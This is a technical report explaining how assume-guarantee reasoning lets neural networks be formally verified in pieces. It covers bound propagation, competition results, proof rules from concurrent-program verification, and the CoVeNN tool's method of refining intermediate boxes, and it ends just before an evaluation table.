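# Assume-guarantee reasoning for verifying neural networks in parts, and white-box analysis as a source of the rules

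## What verifying a neural network means, and why checking it whole is costly

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about what a trained network will do on every input in a given range. Testing can't establish this because there are usually far too many inputs to run. Much of the method comes from the verification of ordinary software and hardware, including assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for systems too large to check in one piece. An engineer proves that each component behaves in a certain way as long as the rest of the system satisfies some assumption, and then proves that the rest of the system does satisfy it. For a neural network, this means cutting the network into pieces and proving something about each piece, because checking the whole network at once takes so much computation.

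### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced and computes a new list, so a network N with n layers is the composition N = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁. In the form given by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper behind an influential early verifier, the values in layer i are

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

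Each number in Vᵢ is the value of one neuron. The weights Wᵢ and biases Bᵢ are the network's parameters, learned in training. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x). It leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is inactive). Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, the layers would combine into a single linear map, and standard linear programming would answer most questions about it.

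A property has the form "for every input x that satisfies A, the output N(x) satisfies B". In assume-guarantee reasoning, A is the assumption and B is the guarantee. In a toy example from the slides of Duong, Shriver and colleagues, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The property to verify is that y₁ > y₂ whenever x₁ is between −2 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.

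Researchers most often check a property called local robustness. A network that assigns image x₀ to class c is locally robust at x₀ if it also assigns c to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small number ε. These images form a box, a set defined by separate lower and upper bounds on each value. One common benchmark uses 32 by 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each, and sets ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Counting whole steps only, each value can stay the same, rise or fall, so even this small box contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images.

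A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs near one image. Other properties cover whole regions of inputs. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks' inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Engineers could write this property down because each input has a plain physical meaning.

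### The check as a search

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies A and whose output violates B. If no such input exists, the property holds. In the toy case above, the verifier searches the input box for a point where y₁ ≤ y₂. The tools share a standard query language, VNN-LIB, whose queries describe the counterexample. So "unsat" (no input satisfies the query) means that the property is proved, and "sat" means that the tool has found a violation. The tool returns "unknown" if it can neither prove the property nor find a counterexample, or if it runs out of time.

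A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns "proved" or "violated". A sound but incomplete verifier may often return "unknown", but its proofs can still be trusted.

Complete verification is computationally hard. Once it is settled which ReLUs are active, the network is linear and easy to check, so a verifier could in principle try every combination. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. For one test set in the field's annual competition, Edoardo Manino translated random logic puzzles (3-SAT formulas, the standard example of a hard search problem) into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A counterexample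 for such a network is a solution of the puzzle.

### Bounding, then splitting

Most current verifiers avoid the full enumeration by first computing bounds on each neuron's value. For example, a very small network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons with values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. The property to prove is y < 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation pushes a box through the network. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2, which is too weak to prove the property. The property is still true, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The box [0, 2] is an overapproximation, meaning that it contains every value the network can produce and some that it cannot. The extra values appear because a box bounds each neuron separately, so it cannot represent the fact that the two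 hidden neurons are never large together.

Linear bound propagation, the core method of the leading tools, keeps some of that information. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. On this input range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. The lower line for a ReLU can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below it. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good lower lines, which is what the "α" in its name refers to.

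On larger networks the linear bounds are often loose too, so the verifier picks a neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of zero, considers the active and inactive cases separately, and computes new bounds for each. In the small example, splitting on the sign of x lets even the crude box method succeed: for x ≥ 0 the second neuron is 0 and y is at most 1, and the case x ≤ 0 is symmetric. The verifier closes each case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again, a procedure called branch and bound. For a ReLU network this procedure is complete, because each case becomes linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, but k successive splits can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Some tools also divide the input range, which works best when there are few inputs.

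Results from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, give a rough idea of how much elaborate verification methods add to simple ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools in the latest round. One of them, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline that runs a quick gradient-guided search for a counterexample, applies linear bounds and stops. On the 3,373 problems in the main track, it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but it is plausible that a simple tool would fall further behind on proofs, because a proof has to cover every input while a single input is enough to show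 a violation.

### How far a "proved" can be trusted

Even if a verification method is sound, the tool that implements it can give wrong results because of bugs. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty, including NeuralSAT with 94 and α,β-CROWN with one. Tools are also penalized for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample, so the penalty count overstates the number of false proofs. Ladner and colleagues suggest a longer-term goal of having each tool produce its proof in a form that another program can check.

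Another gap is that verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. When an output is very close to the boundary of B, the real-valued result can fall inside B and the floating-point result outside it, or the reverse. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, count this mismatch among the sources of unsoundness in the field, and their new version of the query language lets users specify which kind of number they mean.

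### Depth and memory

Deeper networks take more computation to verify for two reasons. First, the verifier computes each layer's bounds from those of earlier layers, so any looseness in the early bounds tends to grow through the network. Looser bounds leave more neurons that could be either active or inactive, and the verifier may have to split each of these into two cases. Second, the bounds themselves take more computation. To bound a neuron in layer 20 tightly, the verifier rewrites it as a linear expression in the values of layer 19, then of layer 18, and so on back to the input. Doing this for every layer of an n-layer network takes about n²/2 such steps, while running the network takes n.

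Each rewriting step needs a table with a row for every neuron under study and a column for every neuron in the earlier layer. For two layers of 50,000 neurons, that is 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Tools reduce this memory use where they can, for example in convolutional layers, which look at small patches of an image, so most entries are zero. But branch and bound increases memory use, because a GPU is fast when it handles many cases at once and each case needs its own bounds. The eight highest-ranked tools of 2026 all chose the competition machine whose GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory. Duong and colleagues argue that networks are growing faster than GPU memory, and they measured memory use rising as a network gets deeper.

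### What verifiers can handle today

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the 24 test sets in the main track in 2026.

| Test set | Kind of network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
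| CIFAR-100 | residual convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | residual convolutional | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days and others never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within 116 seconds each. The field is also growing, from eight competing teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026.

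The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its size overstates what verifiers can do. It has only 18 problems, and some of them let a single pixel vary, which leaves nearly all neurons in the first layers at fixed values. The vision transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models, are about 1,800 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved. The team that proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy cases, so this figure describes hard problems. Another tool, ACT, claimed to solve all 200. That claim is difficult to assess because the team had also removed most problems with a known violation and warns that the set may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

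Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Duong and colleagues assembled seven networks with 10,000 to 706,000 parameters and 20 to 110 layers, and found that existing verifiers, working on each network whole, proved only 14 of 140 properties. The competition includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, and several tools solve every problem on them, but these networks have only two inputs and most of their parameters are zero. Training methods meant to make robustness provable help only up to a point. Konstantin Kaulen used such methods to train six image classifiers for another test set, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and on one network the share reached 14 per cent.

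Some networks intended for real use, such as the ACAS Xu prototypes, are small enough for these tools. Large language models are far too big. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep their sizes secret, but the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Faster GPUs and tighter bounds will let verifiers handle larger networks, but they seem unlikely to close a gap that large while the verifier has to check the whole network at once.

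Engineers who verify other large systems divide the work. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe assume-guarantee reasoning as an attempt to replace one large verification task with local checks on components, and they see finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. A feed-forward network seems a natural candidate because it is a composition of layers and can be cut between any two of them. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to refer to the values in a hidden layer. Cutting the network requires a condition on the values at the cut that is weak enough for the first piece to guarantee and strong enough for the second piece to rely on. Dividing the check helps only if such a condition exists for the given network and property, and if finding it takes less work than checking the network whole.

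## The assume-guarantee proof rules and how they apply to a network

Assume-guarantee reasoning predates neural network verification by decades. It comes from work on concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and affect one another. Checking such a program as a whole is difficult because the states of its processes multiply. Ten processes with 100 states each can be in up to 100¹⁰ combinations of states. A proof that takes the processes one at a time avoids this multiplication, but each process's behaviour depends on what the others do, so a proof about it needs some assumption about them.

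Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process by a pair of assertions. They modelled the pair on the preconditions and postconditions of sequential programs, which state what must hold before code runs and what will hold afterwards. Their processes communicated only by messages. In 1983 Cliff Jones published a method for processes that share memory. Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, took up the modular approach in temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time. Stark (1985), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, wrote each specification as an implication from a "rely" condition, which the program needs from its environment, to a "guarantee" condition, which the program provides. Later writers disagree about whom to credit. Duong and colleagues name Stark, while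 Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, names Misra, Chandy and Jones.

### The basic rule

The simplest proof rule concerns a system with two components, M₁ and M₂. It has two premises:

1. M₁ satisfies the property P whenever its environment satisfies the assumption A.
2. M₂, which is the environment of M₁, satisfies A.

The conclusion is that the whole system satisfies P. A proof rule is sound if true premises never lead to a false conclusion. This one is sound because both components must allow any behavior of the whole system. M₂ allows the behavior, so A holds. M₁ also allows it, and since A holds, so does P. Checking either premise doesn't require examining the combined states of M₁ and M₂.

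The second premise contains no assumption about M₁. In real systems, the components often depend on each other, which makes it tempting to let each assume what the other guarantees.

### Why circular assumptions need an extra argument

The circular version has two premises, that M₁ guarantees P₁ assuming P₂ and that M₂ guarantees P₂ assuming P₁. It concludes that the system satisfies both properties with no assumption. This rule is unsound. In Rushby's counterexample, two variables, x and y, start at 0. M₁ waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, while M₂ waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. P₁ is "x eventually becomes 1" and P₂ is "y eventually becomes 1". Both premises are true, because each process satisfies its property if the other satisfies its own first. But when the two run together, each waits for the other forever, so the conclusion is false.

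Forbidding mutual dependence would rule out too many working systems. Rushby mentions the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems, in which the components need an agreed list of members to keep their clocks synchronized and need synchronized clocks to agree on the list. This dependence isn't circular, because synchronization in one round depends on the list from the round before, which depends on synchronization in the round before that.

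Ken McMillan's circular rule, which Rushby checked with an automated theorem prover, uses this order in time. It requires a proof that the first component makes P₁ hold at each moment if P₂ has held at every earlier moment, and a proof of the same for the second component with P₁ and P₂ swapped. The first moment has no earlier ones, so both properties must hold then unconditionally. If both have held up to some moment, the premises guarantee that both hold at the next, so by induction both always hold. Misra and Chandy's follow-up paper with Smith, *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (1982), had already used a similar induction, on the number of messages sent.

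McMillan's rule gives a correct result for the two waiting processes. Let P₁ now be "x is 0" and P₂ be "y is 0". The first process keeps x at 0 as long as y has been 0 so far, and the second keeps y at 0 as long as x has been 0 so far. The rule then proves that both variables stay at 0 forever, which is the deadlock. The earlier argument failed because "eventually" sets no deadline, so an induction had no first step to start from.

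The repaired rule cannot verify some correct systems. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) showed this for the rule and for several others in practical use. The paper also gave a stronger circular rule that covers every case, and showed how to convert circular proofs into non-circular ones and back. For the properties it studied, circular rules are therefore mainly a convenience, because they match the way engineers think about components that exchange messages.

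A feed-forward network doesn't need a circular rule. Each layer computes its values only from earlier layers, which lets an engineer order the pieces so that every assumption is about the input or an earlier piece. The circularity can return if the network's output affects its next input, as when a network steers a vehicle and the steering changes what the camera sees. The proof then has to cover the vehicle as well, and it again needs an induction over time.

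### The sequential rule

For a network the basic rule takes a simpler form. A contract ⟨A, N, G⟩ means that for every z that satisfies the assumption A, the output N(z) satisfies the guarantee G. Suppose a cut divides a network into a first piece N₁ and a second piece N₂, so that the whole network is N₂ ∘ N₁. The sequential rule is:

from ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩, infer ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩.

A is an assumption about the network's input, and I is the intermediate condition on the values at the cut. The rule is sound because, for any input x that satisfies A, the first contract ensures that N₁(x) satisfies I, and the second then ensures that N₂(N₁(x)) satisfies G. Namjoshi and Trefler point out that the same pattern is familiar from ordinary programming, where one proves a property of two consecutive statements by finding an assertion that holds between them.

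In the general case, cuts divide the network into K pieces, N = N_K ∘ … ∘ N₂ ∘ N₁. The assumption on the input is γ₀, the guarantee on the output is γ_K, and the conditions at the K−1 cuts are γ₁, …, γ_{K−1}. Duong and colleagues prove that if ⟨γₖ₋₁, Nₖ, γₖ⟩ holds for every k from 1 to K, then ⟨γ₀, N, γ_K⟩ holds.

The proof uses induction over the pieces of the network, much as McMillan's rule uses induction over time. Let x be any input that satisfies γ₀, let z₀ = x, and let zₖ = Nₖ(zₖ₋₁) be the values after piece k. The base case holds because x satisfies γ₀. For the induction step, suppose zₖ₋₁ satisfies γₖ₋₁. The contract for piece k then implies that zₖ satisfies γₖ. After K steps, z_K = N(x) satisfies γ_K. Since x was arbitrary, the contract holds for the whole network.

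The guarantee on one side of a cut only has to imply the assumption on the other. For example, if one piece guarantees that a neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the next assumes only that it lies between 0 and 5, the chain still holds. This lets different people or tools work on the two pieces. It also means that if a developer retrains N₁ and leaves N₂ alone, only the first contract needs a new proof.

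Verifying a network in parts can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. Cutting an ACAS Xu network after the third of its six hidden layers leaves two pieces with 150 ReLUs each. In the worst case, each piece has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Because the pieces are checked separately, their counts add up to 2¹⁵¹ instead of multiplying to 2³⁰⁰, the count for the whole network.

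In any proof of this kind, if a verifier wrongly reports one contract as proved, the conclusion for the whole network may be false even though the proof rule is sound. Disproving one contract also doesn't refute the property of the whole network. A counterexample to ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ is a list of values at the cut that satisfies I and leads to a bad output, but there may be no input in A for which N₁ produces those values. For this reason CoVeNN, the tool that Duong and colleagues built on the sequential rule, returns only "unsat" (proved) or "unknown".

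### A first proof for a small network

The following network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- n₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and n₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- n₂₁ = ReLU(0.5n₁₁ − 0.2n₁₂) and n₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5n₁₁ + 0.1n₁₂)
- y₁ = n₂₁ − n₂₂ and y₂ = −y₁

The property to prove is that y₁ > y₂ whenever x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 0. The cut goes between the two hidden layers, so N₁ computes n₁₁ and n₁₂, and N₂ computes the rest.

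For the first contract, x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and largest when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, so it lies between 1 and 3. Similarly, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2. Neither is negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the first layer's values lie in the box [1, 3] × [0, 2], which is the intermediate condition I.

The second contract assumes only that n₁₁ and n₁₂ lie in the box. The expression inside n₂₁ is smallest when n₁₁ = 1 and n₁₂ = 2, where it equals 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so n₂₁ is at least 0.1. The expression inside n₂₂ is largest at the same point, where it equals −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so it is always negative and n₂₂ is 0. Therefore y₁ is at least 0.1, y₂ is at most −0.1, and y₁ > y₂. By the sequential rule, the property holds for the whole network.

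### The strongest and weakest conditions

The box in this example contains values that the first layer never produces. The point used in the second contract, n₁₁ = 1 and n₁₂ = 2, is one of them, because n₁₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which makes n₁₂ equal to 1. On this input range N₁ is linear and maps the square of inputs onto a tilted square with corners (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2). The tilted square has an area of 2 and the box has an area of 4, so half of the box is unreachable. On the tilted square y₁ is at least 0.3, while the box proves only that y₁ is at least 0.1, which is enough here.

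The tilted square is the strongest intermediate condition that N₁ can guarantee. In general, the strongest condition is the set S of all values N₁(x) for inputs x that satisfy A. N₁ guarantees a condition I exactly when I contains S.

The other extreme is the weakest condition N₂ can rely on, which is the set W of all values z at the cut for which N₂(z) satisfies G. The second contract holds exactly when I lies inside W. In the example, y₁ > y₂ means that n₂₁ > n₂₂, which reduces to n₁₁ > 0.4n₁₂ because n₁₁ and n₁₂ are never negative. This single inequality describes all of W.

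An intermediate condition therefore works if and only if it contains S and lies inside W. The table applies this test to six candidates from the example. Each candidate also includes the fact that the first layer's values are at least 0.

| Condition at the cut | Does N₁ guarantee it? | Does it ensure y₁ > y₂? | What it implies for y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁₁ from 2 to 3, n₁₂ from 0 to 2 | no | yes | at least 0.6 |
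| the tilted square (S) | yes | yes | at least 0.3 |
| the box [1, 3] × [0, 2] | yes | yes | at least 0.1 |
| n₁₁ ≥ 1 and n₁₂ ≤ 2 | yes | yes | at least 0.1 |
| n₁₁ > 0.4n₁₂ (W) | yes | yes | above 0 |
| no further condition | yes | no | no lower bound |

The first candidate fails because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives n₁₁ = 1. The last candidate fails because it allows n₁₁ = 0 and n₁₂ = 1, which give y₁ = −0.1. The fourth candidate shows that the proof needed only two of the box's four bounds.

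If the property is true, N₂ sends every value in S to an output that satisfies G, so S lies inside W and is itself a suitable condition. No condition can work if the property is false, because some value in S then lies outside W. The sequential rule is therefore complete, meaning that every true property has a proof that uses it, wherever the cut is. Namjoshi and Trefler prove the corresponding result for concurrent processes in the same way, by choosing the strongest assertion at each step, and remark that the rule is "in some sense, trivially complete".

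It's trivial because choosing S saves no work. With I = S, the first contract is true by definition, and the second is the original question of whether N₂ gives a good output for every value that N₁ produces from A. With I = W, the second contract is true by definition and the first becomes the original question. A useful condition lies between S and W and is simple enough that both checks are easier than checking the whole network.

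S and W are usually complicated. When linear inequalities define A and G, each set is a finite union of flat-sided regions, with up to one region for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs in N₁ (for S) or N₂ (for W). Duong and colleagues say that computing the exact region for hidden neurons is infeasible. W is a little easier than S because testing whether a point z is in W takes only one run of N₂. Testing whether z is in S means searching for an input that N₁ maps to z, which can be hard when N₁ has several layers.

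Most tools therefore choose a family of simple sets in advance, such as boxes, and look for one that contains S and lies inside W. Any box that contains S also contains the smallest box around S, so a suitable box exists exactly when that smallest box is inside W. In the example it is, and a verifier would succeed even if it could only show that n₁₁ ≥ 0.9 and n₁₂ ≤ 2.2, because 0.9 is more than 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88. On some wider input ranges, the smallest box extends outside W even though the property still holds.

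### Proof rules and component rules

"Assume-guarantee rule" can mean a proof rule or a claim about one network, which this report calls a component rule. The sequential rule is a proof rule. It has placeholders for the network and the conditions, and the short induction above proves it for all networks. A component rule, such as "if these neurons are on at this layer, the output is class 5", also has an assumption and a guarantee, but a verifier has to check it for the specific network, and retraining can make it false.

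In the worked example, "if n₁₁ ≥ 1 and n₁₂ ≤ 2, then y₁ > y₂" is a component rule that holds for every input to that network. The rule alone doesn't show which inputs lead to y₁ > y₂, because it supplies only the second premise of the sequential rule. The first premise, that inputs in the given range make n₁₁ ≥ 1 and n₁₂ ≤ 2, needs its own proof.

White-box analysis, the study of a network through its weights and internal activations, can suggest component rules. A researcher who finds that certain neurons are on for nearly every picture of a 5 has a candidate rule, and perhaps a good intermediate condition that a verifier would not have found. The researcher must still prove both premises of the same proof rule.

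Component rules can also start at the input. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu and her co-authors scaled the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network to a common range and chose a central point. They proved that the network advises "clear of conflict" for every input whose five absolute differences from that point add up to at most 0.28. Such a contract covers the network from end to end, so it can serve as a premise in a proof about the aircraft system around it.

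### How software verification finds assumptions

Good assumptions are hard to find for ordinary software too, and for a long time engineers wrote them by hand. Researchers have since automated part of the work, mainly in two ways.

One is to learn the assumption as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The symbols stand for the actions through which M₁ and M₂ interact, and the accepted sequences are those that the assumption allows. A widely used learning algorithm, L\*, builds the automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether one given sequence should be allowed. The tool answers it by running M₁ on the sequence and checking P. An equivalence query asks whether the current automaton is right, and the tool answers by trying the two premises of the basic rule:

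- If M₁ violates P under the current assumption, the assumption is too weak, and L\* uses the violating sequence to strengthen it.
- If M₁ passes but M₂ doesn't satisfy the assumption, the tool runs M₁ on M₂'s offending sequence. Should P fail, this is a real violation in the whole system. Otherwise the assumption is too strong, and L\* weakens it to allow the sequence.
- If both premises hold, the proof is finished.

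The procedure ends because the weakest suitable assumption is a finite automaton, and each failed guess brings the learner closer to it. *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, by Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, examines which proof rules suit this kind of automation.

The other way is abstraction refinement. The tool begins with a coarse model of M₂ that allows everything M₂ can do and more, and uses this model as the assumption. If M₁ violates P under this assumption, the tool checks whether M₂ can produce the behaviour that caused the violation. If it can't, the tool refines the model enough to exclude that behaviour and tries again.

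Automation hasn't made dividing a system routine. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, evaluated automated assume-guarantee reasoning as a way to reduce the effort of verification, and Duong and colleagues cite that study for the point that success depends largely on how one divides the system. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, gave each component of a distributed protocol its own contract. They proved each contract with a local invariant, a formula that is true at the start and stays true through every step of that component. Together the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system. With this method they semi-automatically verified an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. They describe the protocol as beyond the reach of all existing automatic techniques for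 finding invariants.

Much of this machinery depends on components interacting through a sequence of symbols from a finite list. At a cut in a neural network, the interaction is a single list of real numbers. Both kinds of query still make sense. A membership query for W takes one run of N₂, and the two contracts of the sequential rule can serve as the equivalence query. But there is no way to generalize from a counterexample. In an automaton, sequences that lead to the same state have the same continuations, so correcting the treatment of one sequence can correct infinitely many others. A counterexample at a cut is a single point in a continuous space, and removing one point from a condition makes almost no progress. The tool has to remove a whole region around the point, and L\* provides no way to determine the region's shape.

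Real numbers make assumptions harder to learn even in systems with finitely many states. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, tried to learn assumptions for systems whose steps have probabilities. They gave up membership queries because the learner would have had to guess the probabilities to pose one. They also proved that learning such systems from counterexamples is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. The problem becomes decidable under a condition that their way of generating counterexamples satisfies.

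Large cuts add to the difficulty. A box for a layer of 50,000 neurons has 100,000 bounds, and a counterexample to the second contract shows that the box is too large but not which bounds to tighten. Abstraction refinement seems to suit networks better, since a verifier can already compute a coarse condition that N₁ is sure to meet and then try to tighten it. CoVeNN works roughly like this, but it doesn't yet use counterexamples to decide where to tighten, which Duong and colleagues list as future work.

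## Computing the intermediate conditions with a verifier

Even when a verifier can't prove a property of a whole network, it can often bound the values at a cut partway through. CoVeNN, a tool by Duong and colleagues, turns such bounds into intermediate conditions. It chooses the cuts, decides which property to check for each piece, and adjusts the conditions when a check fails. An existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN in the experiments, does all the proving. CoVeNN works forward from the assumption on the input, while other methods start from the output property and look for values that are certain to satisfy it.

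### Choosing the cuts

CoVeNN leaves a network whole if the underlying verifier can handle it. Otherwise it uses four heuristics to choose the cuts:

- Cut where a layer begins, because existing verifiers support pieces of that shape well.
- Cut where few values cross, because every value adds two bounds to the intermediate condition.
- Cut late in the network, because this makes the computed condition less imprecise.
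- Make each piece as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are fewer pieces.

Using few cuts makes sense because the box at each cut discards the verifier's information about how neurons depend on one another. The heuristics can conflict, for instance when the narrowest point of a network comes early. Some architectures have an obvious place to cut. A variational autoencoder (VAE), one of the two architectures that Duong and colleagues tested, compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from the code, so the natural cut is at the code.

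### A coarse box at each cut

The verifier takes the input assumption γ₀ and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron at the first cut. These bounds form the box γ₁. The verifier then uses γ₁ as its only assumption about the input to the second piece, computes a box γ₂ at the second cut, and continues in this way to the output. If the verifier is sound, each box contains every value the piece can produce from the box before it, so computing the boxes also proves every contract in the chain. This saves memory because the GPU needs to hold only one piece at a time.

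CoVeNN checks the output property by adding it to the network as a final layer, which is common practice. For y₁ ≥ y₂, the added output is y₁ − y₂. The verifier computes a lower bound on this output, and if the bound is at least 0, the property holds and CoVeNN stops. The boxes are usually too coarse to prove the property on the first attempt.

### Tightening the boxes

CoVeNN then tries to shrink the boxes. In each round, it goes through all the pieces except the last and does the following:

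1. **Sample.** A gradient search looks for inputs to the piece, within its current assumption, that make each neuron at the cut as small or as large as possible. This gives a sampled lower bound and a sampled upper bound for each neuron.
2. **Interpolate.** CoVeNN sets a target between the sampled bound and the coarse one.
3. **Select.** It keeps only the targets for the neurons with the widest intervals, for example the widest 128.
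4. **Check.** The verifier tries to prove each of these targets.
5. **Loosen.** If the verifier can't prove a target, CoVeNN relaxes it by the amount the verifier reports.

If a neuron's coarse bounds are L_c and U_c and its sampled bounds are L_s and U_s, the targets are

L = L_s − F(L_s − L_c) and U = U_s + F(U_c − U_s).

The factor F is between 0 and 1. At F = 0 the target is the sampled bound, and at F = 1 it is the coarse bound, which the verifier has already proved. The sampled bounds would be the most useful for the next piece, but they are probably false. Gradient search rarely finds the exact extreme, so some other input is likely to give a value slightly outside the sampled range, and the targets leave some margin for this.

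The loosening step uses the bound that a verifier computes when it checks a target. Suppose the target for a neuron Y is Y ≥ t. The verifier computes a lower bound ℓ on Y − t. If ℓ is at least 0, it has proved the target. If ℓ is negative, it has failed to prove the target but has still proved that Y ≥ t + ℓ, and CoVeNN uses t + ℓ as the new lower bound. For an upper target Y ≤ t, the verifier instead computes a lower bound ℓ on t − Y, and if the check fails, the new upper bound is t − ℓ. The bound from a failed check is often tighter than the previous one.

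Every refined bound is sound because CoVeNN adds it to a box only after the verifier has proved it for every value that the piece's assumption allows. The sampled values only determine which targets CoVeNN tries. CoVeNN leaves the other bounds at the cut unchanged, and these remain valid when the box before them shrinks, because a guarantee that holds for every point of a box also holds for any smaller box inside it. The sequential rule therefore still applies to the current boxes at any stage.

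Duong and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a toy network cut into two pieces, with two neurons, n₂₁ and n₂₂, at the cut. With F = 1/2, their formula gives the targets in the table, but their paper prints ±3 and ±5, which no single value of F would produce. The last row uses the final bounds from their example.

| Box at the cut | n₂₁ | n₂₂ | Does the first piece guarantee it? | Is it enough for the second piece? |
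|---|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | ±5 | ±10 | yes | no |
| sampled | ±2 | ±4 | no | yes |
| target | ±3.5 | ±7 | not for n₂₁ | yes |
| refined | ±4 | ±7 | yes | yes |

To get from the target to the refined box, the verifier would report ℓ = −0.5 for both bounds on n₂₁ and ℓ = 0 for both bounds on n₂₂. In their slides, Duong and colleagues mark the second contract as failing on the sampled and interpolated boxes. That can't be right if the contract holds on the refined box, because both boxes lie inside it. The only problem with the smaller boxes is that the first piece doesn't guarantee its outputs will stay inside them.

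After each round the verifier checks the last piece again. CoVeNN stops when that check succeeds, after four rounds, or after an hour. If the sampled bounds stayed the same and the verifier proved every target exactly, four rounds with F = 1/3 would shrink the gap between the coarse and sampled bounds to 1/81 of its original size.

The number of neurons tightened per round matters more than F. With NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 83 of the 140 test properties when it tightened 64 neurons at a time. It proved the most with 128 neurons, where the choice between F = 1/3 and F = 1/2 changed the total by one property. With 256 neurons the total fell to 91 or 92, depending on F, because the extra checks often used up the hour.

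### The evaluation

Duong and colleagues tested seven networks trained on small colour images, with 20 properties for each. Three were variational autoencoders, and their properties required each value in the reconstruction to stay within a fixed distance of the original for every slightly altered version of an image. The other four were residual networks (ResNets), which are image classifiers with shortcut connections that skip some layers. Their properties required local robustness. All runs used one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

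The table gives the number of properties proved out of 20. "NS" stands for NeuralSAT and "αβ" for α,β-CROWN. The version without refinement uses NeuralSAT and stops after the coarse boxes.

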